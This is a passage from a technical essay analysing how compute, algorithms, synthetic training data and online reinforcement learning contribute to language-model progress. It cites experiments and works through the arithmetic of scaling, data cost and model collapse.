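where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If compute then stopped growing, capability would stop at T², however good the algorithms became.

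### Other experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the largest innovations depend on compute. They surveyed the literature and estimated from 2017 translation results that the Transformer gave a gain of 20× to 50×. The smaller of two Transformers matched or beat a rival that used 23 times as much compute, and the larger performed about as well as a system that used 52 times as much. The larger Transformer used about seven times the compute of the smaller, so the advantage again grew with scale, although the two rivals were different systems.

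They then trained small models in the style of GPT-2 at two sizes. Three innovations that they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. The innovations that they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and roughly broke even at the larger size. This fits the hypothesis, but the larger models showed no clear advantage, and two sizes are too few to establish how the gain changes with scale. One of the first three innovations was FlashAttention, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as saving time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

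Henry Josephson, one of the team, discussed the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) and guessed that compute-dependent innovations account for "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gain. Such percentages depend heavily on how the gains are combined. If one innovation gives a 50× gain and another gives 3.5×, the first accounts for 93% of their sum but only 76% of their combined logarithmic gain.

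Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs worldwide are at the largest scale. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale. If he is right, developers need growing budgets for experiments, but not a record-sized run for every idea.

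*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reports a test at larger scale, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. The test did not include LSTMs, so it cannot confirm the difference in slope. It combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better designs alone gained 3.7× and better data alone 12.0×.

Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. Improving both together gained 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 3.7× and 12.0× gives 44×. Gundlach's team found a similar overlap between components. Combining improvements at a fixed scale produced no extra gain in either experiment.

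### Why historical data cannot settle the question

As with model size and data, researchers can detect an interaction between compute and algorithms only if the two vary separately. The historical record includes many old methods at small scale and new methods at large scale, but few old methods at large scale, because developers had no reason to train an LSTM with a 2023 compute budget. Small modern models are more common, but many were trained on the output of larger models, so their own training compute leaves out some of the compute used to produce them.

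The same problem appears in the constant-elasticity function from the previous section. If compute and algorithms have equal weights, and one is set to 1 and the other to 2, output is 1.33 when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 1.41 when it is 1, and 1.46 when it is 2. Ordinary noise in the data could hide those differences. With inputs of 1 and 100, output would be about 2, 10 or 30 for the same three elasticities, and the elasticity would be easy to estimate. But developers rarely combine inputs that unevenly.

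Tamay Besiroglu, who led the work on the corrected Chinchilla law, has remarked that software and hardware improved at strikingly similar rates both before and during the deep-learning era, which he takes as evidence that they are complements. Scale-dependent algorithms would produce that pattern, since measured efficiency would rise whenever compute did. Growing investment in both chips and researchers would also produce it, even if chips and algorithms did not interact.

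Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from algorithms by comparing models within a family. They used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The team estimated k by comparing models in the same family, which share a training recipe. It then calculated how fast b rose among the leading models, which implied that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

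The estimate depends heavily on k. Of the three model families, LLaMA implied gains of fivefold a year, LLaMA 2 fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. The method also assumes that new algorithms never change k, which rules out gains that depend on scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they had too little data to test it.

Developers also choose their compute and data knowing how good their algorithms are, which can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the bias can go either way. If companies with better algorithms also use more data, some of the algorithmic gain is counted as a gain from data and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if better algorithms let companies use less data. In the paper's simulations, when algorithm quality and data use were moderately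 correlated, estimates of a true 45% annual improvement ranged from 16.5% to 93%.

Whitfill also compared the benefit of extra data in controlled experiments with the benefit estimated from historical models. The exponent was about 0.37 in the experiments and about 0.04 in the historical estimate. As a first pass, this suggests that *Algorithmic progress in language models* overstates the growth rate about ninefold. A threefold yearly gain would then become a gain of 13%. He warns that the exponents might differ for many other reasons.

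The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the compute needed to recognise images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, close to the best models of the time, it halved every 0.67 months.

### Estimates of yearly software progress

Software progress means that better algorithms or better data reduce the training compute needed for the same capability. The Epoch AI essay collects several estimates, including ones by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. These estimates appear below with the newer results. The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals and others show how the estimate varies with the assumptions.

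| Source | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI essay, author's guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

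The two lowest estimates come from controlled experiments and have the narrowest ranges, but they cover only part of software progress. Patel and Han's runs were too small to show many scale-dependent gains, and neither experiment includes post-training, which the Epoch AI essay's guess does include. The essay estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. That was a single jump, and there is too little public data on post-training compute to turn it into a yearly rate.

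Most of the higher estimates come from models whose developers were increasing compute at the same time. If scale-dependent innovations caused much of the gain, these estimates already include the interaction between compute and algorithms and attribute all of it to software. In that case, a forecast that multiplies 4.1-fold growth in compute by threefold growth in software already includes the interaction. The forecast would be too low if compute began growing faster or if a new design had a steeper scaling curve than the Transformer, and too high if compute growth slowed.

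## Turning compute into training data

Some of the software progress in those estimates comes from better data, and developers now make much of that data by running models. If developers can turn compute into training data, a shortage of human text need not hold back those with plenty of chips. How well this works depends on what a model already trained on the web can learn from generated text.

### How developers make synthetic data

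To make a model better at programming, a developer might start with 10,000 task descriptions, each with tests that a correct program must pass. The model writes 16 programs for every task. The developer runs all 160,000, discards those that fail, removes near-duplicates, and trains the next model on the rest. In mathematics, solutions can be checked against a known final answer or by a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Essays and advice have no such test, so a person or a stronger model has to judge them.

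If the developer repeats the cycle with each new model, errors can build up. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a procedure meant to prevent this. In each round, the developer generates far more candidate instructions than needed, selects a fixed number and gets answers from a trusted labeller. The developer then trains on all the labelled data collected so far, starting from the same base model each time rather than from the previous round's model.

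For pre-training, developers can have a model rewrite web pages rather than solve tasks. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this, using over a trillion generated tokens. Models trained on a mixture of original and rewritten pages averaged 15.31 across 12 benchmarks with the best rewriting instruction, which turned each page into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. The average was 13.77 for the best collection of ordinary web text and 13.14 when pages were paraphrased in the style of Wikipedia.

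### Where new information enters

The data processing inequality is a theorem which implies that processing data cannot add information about the world that the data lacked. A model that rewrites its own training text will not discover a fact missing from it, but the rewriting can make the facts easier to learn. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A", so stating the reverse helps even though it adds no information. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got better at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings.

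New information has to come from outside the model. A pass-or-fail result from a test or proof checker supplies at most one bit per candidate. The people who choose the tasks and write the tests supply much more, because they decide what the model practises and what counts as success. Even pass-or-fail results can be valuable, though. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset.

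The checker's errors matter most on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the model gets 20% of its attempts right, about a sixth of the accepted solutions are wrong. If the model gets only 1% right, about five sixths are wrong. A checker that is good enough for routine exercises may therefore be too inaccurate for problems at the limit of the model's ability.

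Over many rounds, a model trained on whatever a checker accepts will drift towards the checker's mistakes. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives a bound on the damage. If rewards lie between −C and C, the model's true average reward in the long run is at least

reward according to the checker − C√(2ε),

where ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checker and the truth, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Halving the possible shortfall requires a fourfold reduction in ε.

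### What an accepted example costs

Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes roughly six. If a model trains on text it wrote, generating that text therefore adds about a third to the compute needed for training. If a filter rejects four candidates out of five, generation takes about 1.7 times as much compute as training.

Small generators need much less compute, and they seem to be good enough for rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from generators with more than about a billion parameters, except with one complicated instruction. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but that 70 billion gave no further improvement. The two groups found different thresholds, but in both experiments,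 using more compute to run a larger rephraser soon stopped producing better data.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a generator with about a billion parameters accounted for 26.7% of the total compute used to train a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The whole process used 5.0 times as much compute as repeating the original text for the smaller model and 2.6 times as much for the larger. Most of the extra compute went to longer training rather than to producing the text.

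The costs are different for data that need checking. Suppose a developer wants 500,000 correct solutions of 2,000 tokens each. Generation costs an assumed $1 per million tokens, and running the tests costs a tenth of a cent per candidate. If 20% of candidates pass, the developer must generate and test 2.5 million candidates.

| Case | Generation | Checking | Total | Total if generation is ten times cheaper |
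|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% pass automatic tests | $5,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $3,000 |
| 1% pass automatic tests | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| 20% pass, people check at $2 each | $5,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,005,000 | $5,000,500 |

If generation becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of only 2.5 when tests are automatic, and barely changes when people do the checking. The developer could also use the savings to attempt harder problems. At the lower price, the original $7,500 would pay for 6.25 million candidates, enough to get 500,000 correct solutions to problems that the model solves 8% of the time.

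### Distillation and new capabilities

Distillation means training a student model on the output of a stronger teacher. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Training both models took 3% more compute than training the teacher alone, and the extra compute produced a slightly weaker model that takes less compute to run. The gain seems more than thirtyfold only if the teacher's training compute is left out.

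Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce, which mostly helps developers who are catching up. It does not by itself produce a model better than the best teacher. Leading developers may still use one of their own models to teach another. For example, OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5, according to the essay.

Synthetic data can improve the most capable models if the examples are better than what the generator usually produces. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If a checker can pick out the successes, the next model can train on them and solve the problem more often on its first attempt. Online reinforcement learning repeats this process with new attempts from each updated model.

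Most experiments with rephrased text use a generator stronger than the student, which makes it hard to rule out distillation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* by using no teacher. They used a small outside model to help find pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the code implementing it, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write one document given the other. The trained model wrote 75 billion new tokens from 10 billion tokens of web text.

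They then trained models from scratch for 200 billion tokens each. Adding the synthetic documents raised average accuracy by 2.32 percentage points compared with repeating the original text 20 times. Using 20 times as much real text raised it by 5.54 points, so the synthetic documents achieved 42% of that gain. In a run of a trillion tokens they achieved 48%, although both gains were smaller. These comparisons match runs by training tokens, so they leave out the compute used to generate the synthetic documents. By the rule of thumb above, generating 75 billion tokens takes as much compute as training on 25 billion, or an eighth of the compute for the smaller run.

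The generator also made fewer factual errors at larger scale. Automated checks found errors in 15.1% of the documents it wrote for the smaller run and 8.7% of those for the larger run, compared with 1.8% of real documents. More training made the model a better source of training data, so compute and synthetic data can directly reinforce each other.

### How much "algorithmic progress" is data progress

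The researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. According to the Epoch AI essay, his strongest evidence is the shift to targeted synthetic data. Developers also pay heavily for data. Surge AI, which supplies human-written examples and ratings, had revenue of over $1 billion, and by the essay's estimate, the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic is in the billions.

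Model designs seem to have changed too little to explain the measured gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold improvement in efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 has a different attention mechanism and uses a mixture of experts, but those changes are far too small to account for that. The controlled runs by Patel and Han also support Millidge, since better data produced about twice the gain of better designs on a logarithmic scale.

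Some of this evidence is weak. Spending on data shows how much developers value it, but not how much it improves their models. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. An earlier statistical breakdown of the gains attributed most of them to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Gains that grow with compute, such as those from switching to Transformers, could also account for much of the progress without any improvement in data.

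Data aimed at benchmarks can also raise scores more than it improves general ability. Still, Millidge is probably right that data contributed a lot, and the two explanations are compatible, since better data could itself make a scaling curve steeper. The distinction matters for forecasts because better data might improve models without larger training runs, in which case compute would be less of a bottleneck than the experiments on model design suggest.

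### The best share of synthetic data

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with pages rephrased in clear English, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and newly written "textbooks". Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained only on web text. But models trained on a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as the web-only models 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets.

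The best share of clearly rephrased text in the training data was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in the smallest runs to 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. These experiments overstate the benefit of synthetic data because the web text was unfiltered, and rephrasing partly acts as a filter.

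Other experiments support much larger shares of synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues found that every share from 10% to 90% beat their filtered web baseline. Kim and colleagues limited real text to 200 million tokens but set no limit on training compute. In their best mixtures, 75% to 90% of the training data came from a synthetic stream that also contained a copy of each real document.

A likely reason for the difference is how much real text each team had. Kang's team had plenty, so each synthetic token replaced a fresh human one, while Kim's team had so little that each synthetic token replaced a repeat of text the model had already seen. A large synthetic share is much more useful when real text is that scarce.

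### Whether larger models gain more

If compute and synthetic data reinforce each other, larger models should gain more from the same synthetic data. Kim and colleagues tested this by increasing the student model from 300 million to 1.5 billion parameters while using the same generator. All three of their methods reduced the loss more for the larger student, even though it started from a lower loss. This is also evidence that the gains don't come purely from distillation, which should help less as the student gets closer to its teacher.

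Results from Niklaus and colleagues suggest the same. They trained student models of four sizes on text from two generators, one with 270 million parameters and one with a billion. The average scores were as follows.

| Student's parameters | Text from weaker generator | Text from stronger generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 1.18 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 1.51 |
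| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 2.17 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 2.46 |

Better synthetic data raised the smallest student's score by 11% and the largest student's by 17%, so the largest student gained more in proportional as well as absolute terms. But the gains from using a larger generator soon level off. Replacing the billion-parameter generator with a 12-billion-parameter one raised the largest student's score by only another 0.21.

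Larger models also seem able to use more synthetic data. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that the best share of synthetic documents rose from about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model to about 25%, the largest share tried, for a 6-billion-parameter model. When *Optimsyn* (2026) trained existing base models on synthetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving on most benchmarks at 25,000 to 30,000 examples, while a 14-billion-parameter model did best overall with 40,000.

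Kang and colleagues found the opposite. With the data budget fixed at 50 billion tokens, a high share of synthetic text hurt larger models more, and the fitted curves implied that the advantage of adding textbooks would shrink with model size. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reports a similar result for tiny language models of 16 to 51 million parameters. When 90% of the training data was synthetic, larger models were hurt more at small and intermediate budgets. But in another experiment from the same paper, adding high-quality synthetic data to a fixed amount of real data consistently improved the models, and the gain grew with the amount of synthetic data.

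So synthetic data and model size appear to reinforce each other when synthetic data adds to scarce human text, but to work against each other when it replaces plentiful human text. Leading developers are moving towards the first case, because their compute is growing faster than the supply of text. But none of these student models had more than 14 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues warn that their trends need testing above 100 billion.

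### Model collapse

Training on model output can also make models worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety. This effect, known as model collapse, removes rare content first. Suppose one in a thousand of the documents a model generates mentions a particular disease. If the next model trains on 1,000 of those documents, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. The next model then won't generate documents about it, so the disease will also be missing from its successor's training data.

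Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. Developers avoid it if they add each round of synthetic data to the original human data. The rare documents stay in the collection, although their share shrinks. After ten synthetic rounds, each as large as the original collection, human text makes up an eleventh of the total.

Later results are mixed. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable without any real data, and cites a proof that training is stable only if the share of real data is high enough. Kang and colleagues, who tested only one round of training, saw no such damage from rephrased text, but their synthetic textbooks did produce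 the pattern that theories of collapse predict, especially with little data.

Part of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. *Context Collapse* (2026) draws on a survey that found eight definitions. The strictest counts any loss of performance compared with training on real data alone. Others require a change in the scaling law or the disappearance of rare cases. A model can therefore count as collapsed under one definition and still be better than its predecessor.

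Developers who filter their data and keep the human originals can probably avoid model collapse. But clean human data is getting harder to collect. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that the web is filling with synthetic text that is indistinguishable from human writing, so new collections will contain it.

### The stock of human text

High-quality text is scarcer than the size of web collections suggests. DCLM, a widely used collection of filtered web pages, has 4 trillion tokens, but about 80% are duplicates. Yang and colleagues started with a deduplicated version of 769 billion tokens and had 482 billion left after cleaning the text and dropping long documents. The language model Chinchilla was trained on nearly three times that amount in 2022. Filtering the web more loosely would leave far more text than DCLM has, but of lower average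 quality.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has for leading language models, a stock of text ten times as large would last less than three years longer. This assumes Chinchilla's recipe, under which the number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute, so demand for text grows about 2.2-fold a year.

The same calculation shows how much extra time synthetic data provides. Kim and colleagues estimated that rephrasing each document 32 times helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, although the rephrasings contained about 18 times as many tokens as the originals. The benefit had nearly levelled off by then. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations between them raised the figure to 1.80. The method of Yang and colleagues achieved 42% of the gain from 20 times as much text, which is equivalent to having roughly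 3.5 times as much if accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data.

| Method | Equivalent increase in real text | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 32 rephrasings per document | 1.48× | 6 months |
| Inserted explanations | 1.80× | 9 months |
| Synthetic related documents | about 3.5× | 19 months |
| Using all the text four times | about 4× | 21 months |

The last row is based on earlier experiments, cited by Yang and colleagues, in which up to four repetitions of the same text worked almost as well as fresh text. All these figures come from small models, and larger models may gain more. Even so, rewriting existing text seems to postpone the shortage by months or a couple of years rather than end it.

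In code and mathematics, a developer can keep generating problems as long as a computer can check the answers, so the training data is not a fixed stock. The limits are the supply of useful tasks and the accuracy of the checks. Generating more text does not help with facts that nobody has written down. To learn how a new drug affects patients, for example, someone has to run a trial.

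## Online reinforcement learning in language models

When a computer can check the answers, a developer can train a model directly on its own attempts. Unlike training on filtered synthetic data, online reinforcement learning always uses attempts from a current version of the model, and lets the model learn from its failures as well as its successes.

### One update

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and a checker scores each attempt. The training program then compares each score with the average for the group:

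advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

The update makes tokens more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. A cap on the size of each change keeps one batch of attempts from altering the model too much.

Suppose a model tries an algebra problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

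The table gives the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures, which the model needs in order to learn from the group.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

A better base model makes hard tasks worth training on. If it solves a task in 1% of attempts instead of 0.1%, the task yields about nine times as many useful groups of attempts. But tasks that the model now solves 99% of the time become nearly useless for training, so the developer has to keep finding harder ones.

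Reinforcement learning can stall unless the tasks get harder as the model improves. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), an agent trained to search the web stopped improving at 64.7% on the GAIA benchmark once it had exhausted the training tasks at its level. Training on harder tasks raised its score to 71.3%.

A model that almost never succeeds can stall at the start of reinforcement learning. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) shows mathematically how supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, helps it get past this stall. In the paper's model, better pre-training also raises the share of a given fine-tuning budget that should go to reinforcement learning.

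### What the training consumes

Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, tasks that can be scored reliably, and a lot of inference (running the model to produce output). Inference took most of the hardware in the main experiments of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). A typical run used 64 GPUs to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. Each update used 768 attempts of up to about 14,000 tokens, or as many as 11 million tokens in total.

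If generation became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, the same money would buy about 3.6 times as much of this training. If generation were free, the same money would buy only five times as much, because updating the model would still cost money.

Tool calls add another cost when training agents. The agent in *LiteResearcher* made 73.2 million tool calls during training, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 at commercial prices. The project ran its own search and browsing tools instead, and these responded 10 to 46 times faster.

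Reinforcement learning tasks seem to stay useful for more repetitions than pre-training text does. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often the model saw each mathematics problem. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but 100 did. The limit for pre-training text is about four. A likely reason is that the model writes new attempts each time it returns to a problem.

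### How performance rises with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They found that the success rate R on problems held out from training followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645 and a B of 1.7. With that B, the model makes 91% of its possible gain by four times C_mid and 98% by ten times.

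Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same part of the run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model's success rate levelled off near 65%.

The ceiling applies to a fixed model, recipe and set of problems, so developers can raise it by changing them. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. These improvements overlap, as the components of the Transformer did. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, undoing any one of them changed the ceiling little and mostly affected how fast the model approached it.

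Later studies suggest that not every curve is so predictable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the accuracy of such forecasts depends on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to play games for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment. Meta reports that its model Muse Spark's success rose smoothly in proportion to the logarithm of training steps, but it measured this on the training tasks.

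Developers have recently increased compute for reinforcement learning much faster than total compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar one from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. This was possible because reinforcement learning began as a small share of total compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, so it could grow about 27-fold before matching it. After that, it could not keep growing much faster than total compute. This one-time catch-up may help explain the faster benchmark trend since 2024.

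### Varying the base model and reinforcement learning together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because varying both pre-training and reinforcement learning would be extremely expensive with large language models. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games written as sequences of tokens, then fine-tuned them on examples that explored several lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every correct move.

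Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the success rate fitted the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

L is the loss after pre-training, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the compute for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function g is the improvement from ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning, and rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T. The models that had seen more games therefore started higher and also improved faster.

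Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics when they applied reinforcement learning to versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pre-trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Longer pre-training led to faster improvement, though they did not vary the size of the model in this test.

The result resembles the 0.2xy term in the earlier example, where steady growth in both inputs made output accelerate. But some of the interaction may come from measuring success as a percentage. Suppose ten times as much reinforcement learning doubles any model's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). A weak model would go from 5% to 9.5%, a gain of 4.5 points, and a stronger one from 20% to 33%, a gain of 13 points. The stronger model would seem to learn faster, though both models' odds doubled.

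Pre-training data also seems to matter more than model size. In the chess experiments, larger models improved only slightly faster after the same number of tokens. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model did better at competition mathematics before and after reinforcement learning, but did not gain more from it. The smaller model's gain became much larger when they added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to its pre-training.

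Tan and colleagues did find an advantage for larger models. In the 63 models they trained, which had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the share of unsolved problems fell faster as size increased, though the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. But this measure, like a success rate, is hard to compare between models that start at different levels. Doubling the odds of success cuts failures by 17% for a model that starts with a 20% success rate and by 38% for one that starts at 60%.

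The data a model is trained on just before reinforcement learning can raise or lower its final score. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares mixtures of data for mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and then applies the same reinforcement learning to every model. Without mid-training, the final score was 0.095. An equal mixture of 15 datasets raised it to 0.117, a mixture designed by people to 0.175, and one designed by Claude Opus 5.5 to 0.319. Three of the mixtures designed by other AI agents lowered it to between 0.039 and 0.051. The final scores alone do not separate what the models learned in mid-training from any improvement in how well they learned during reinforcement learning.

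Khatri and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by estimating performance ceilings from fitted curves. They also applied reinforcement learning to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model much larger than their 8-billion-parameter model. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of reinforcement-learning compute would bring the smaller model up to Scout's ceiling. The two models also differ in design and pre-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it suggests that reinforcement learning cannot easily replace a good base model, so the base model becomes a bottleneck.

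Developers should therefore expand both, and the best split changes slowly. Shen and colleagues' formula implies that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, the best share rises and then falls as the total budget grows. Neither result supports moving nearly all compute into reinforcement learning.

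### New abilities or existing ones

In 2025 Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them when k was large.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. It succeeds on 10% of first attempts, and with 100 attempts at each problem it almost certainly solves all ten. After training, it solves six of the problems in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. Its success rate on first attempts has risen to 54%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it now solves only six.

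Cheng and colleagues mostly saw this pattern when they trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised the model's first-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. After training, the Qwen model used fewer strategies per question (an average of 2.66, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

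A strategy missing from 16 of the base model's answers may still be one the model already uses. If it uses the strategy 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of the 16 answers contains it. Cheng and colleagues show that training can widen the range of problems a model solves just by making rare strategies more common.

Longer training may teach a model new strategies. In the ProRL study, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Shen and colleagues could see every move their chess models considered. On hard puzzles, training raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also made some wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why training hardly improved the larger models' success rate within 16 attempts.

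Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered the success rate within 32 attempts when it followed supervised fine-tuning, but raised it when applied directly to the base model. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from the usual order of training. Still, 32 attempts are too few to show that the base model could not have found the same solutions.

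The evidence favours Yue and colleagues on many mathematics problems, but not in general. Even when reinforcement learning adds no new strategies, it can give a model abilities that are new in practice. If training raises a model's reliability on each step of a job from 80% to 98%, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake rises from about one in five billion to 13%. Before training, the model could complete the job in principle, but no developer could afford the billions of attempts it would typically take.

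### Information per unit of compute

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks is very inefficient because a long attempt yields so little information. A pass-or-fail score on an attempt of 14,000 tokens gives at most one bit, and only if success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it gives 0.08 bits on average.

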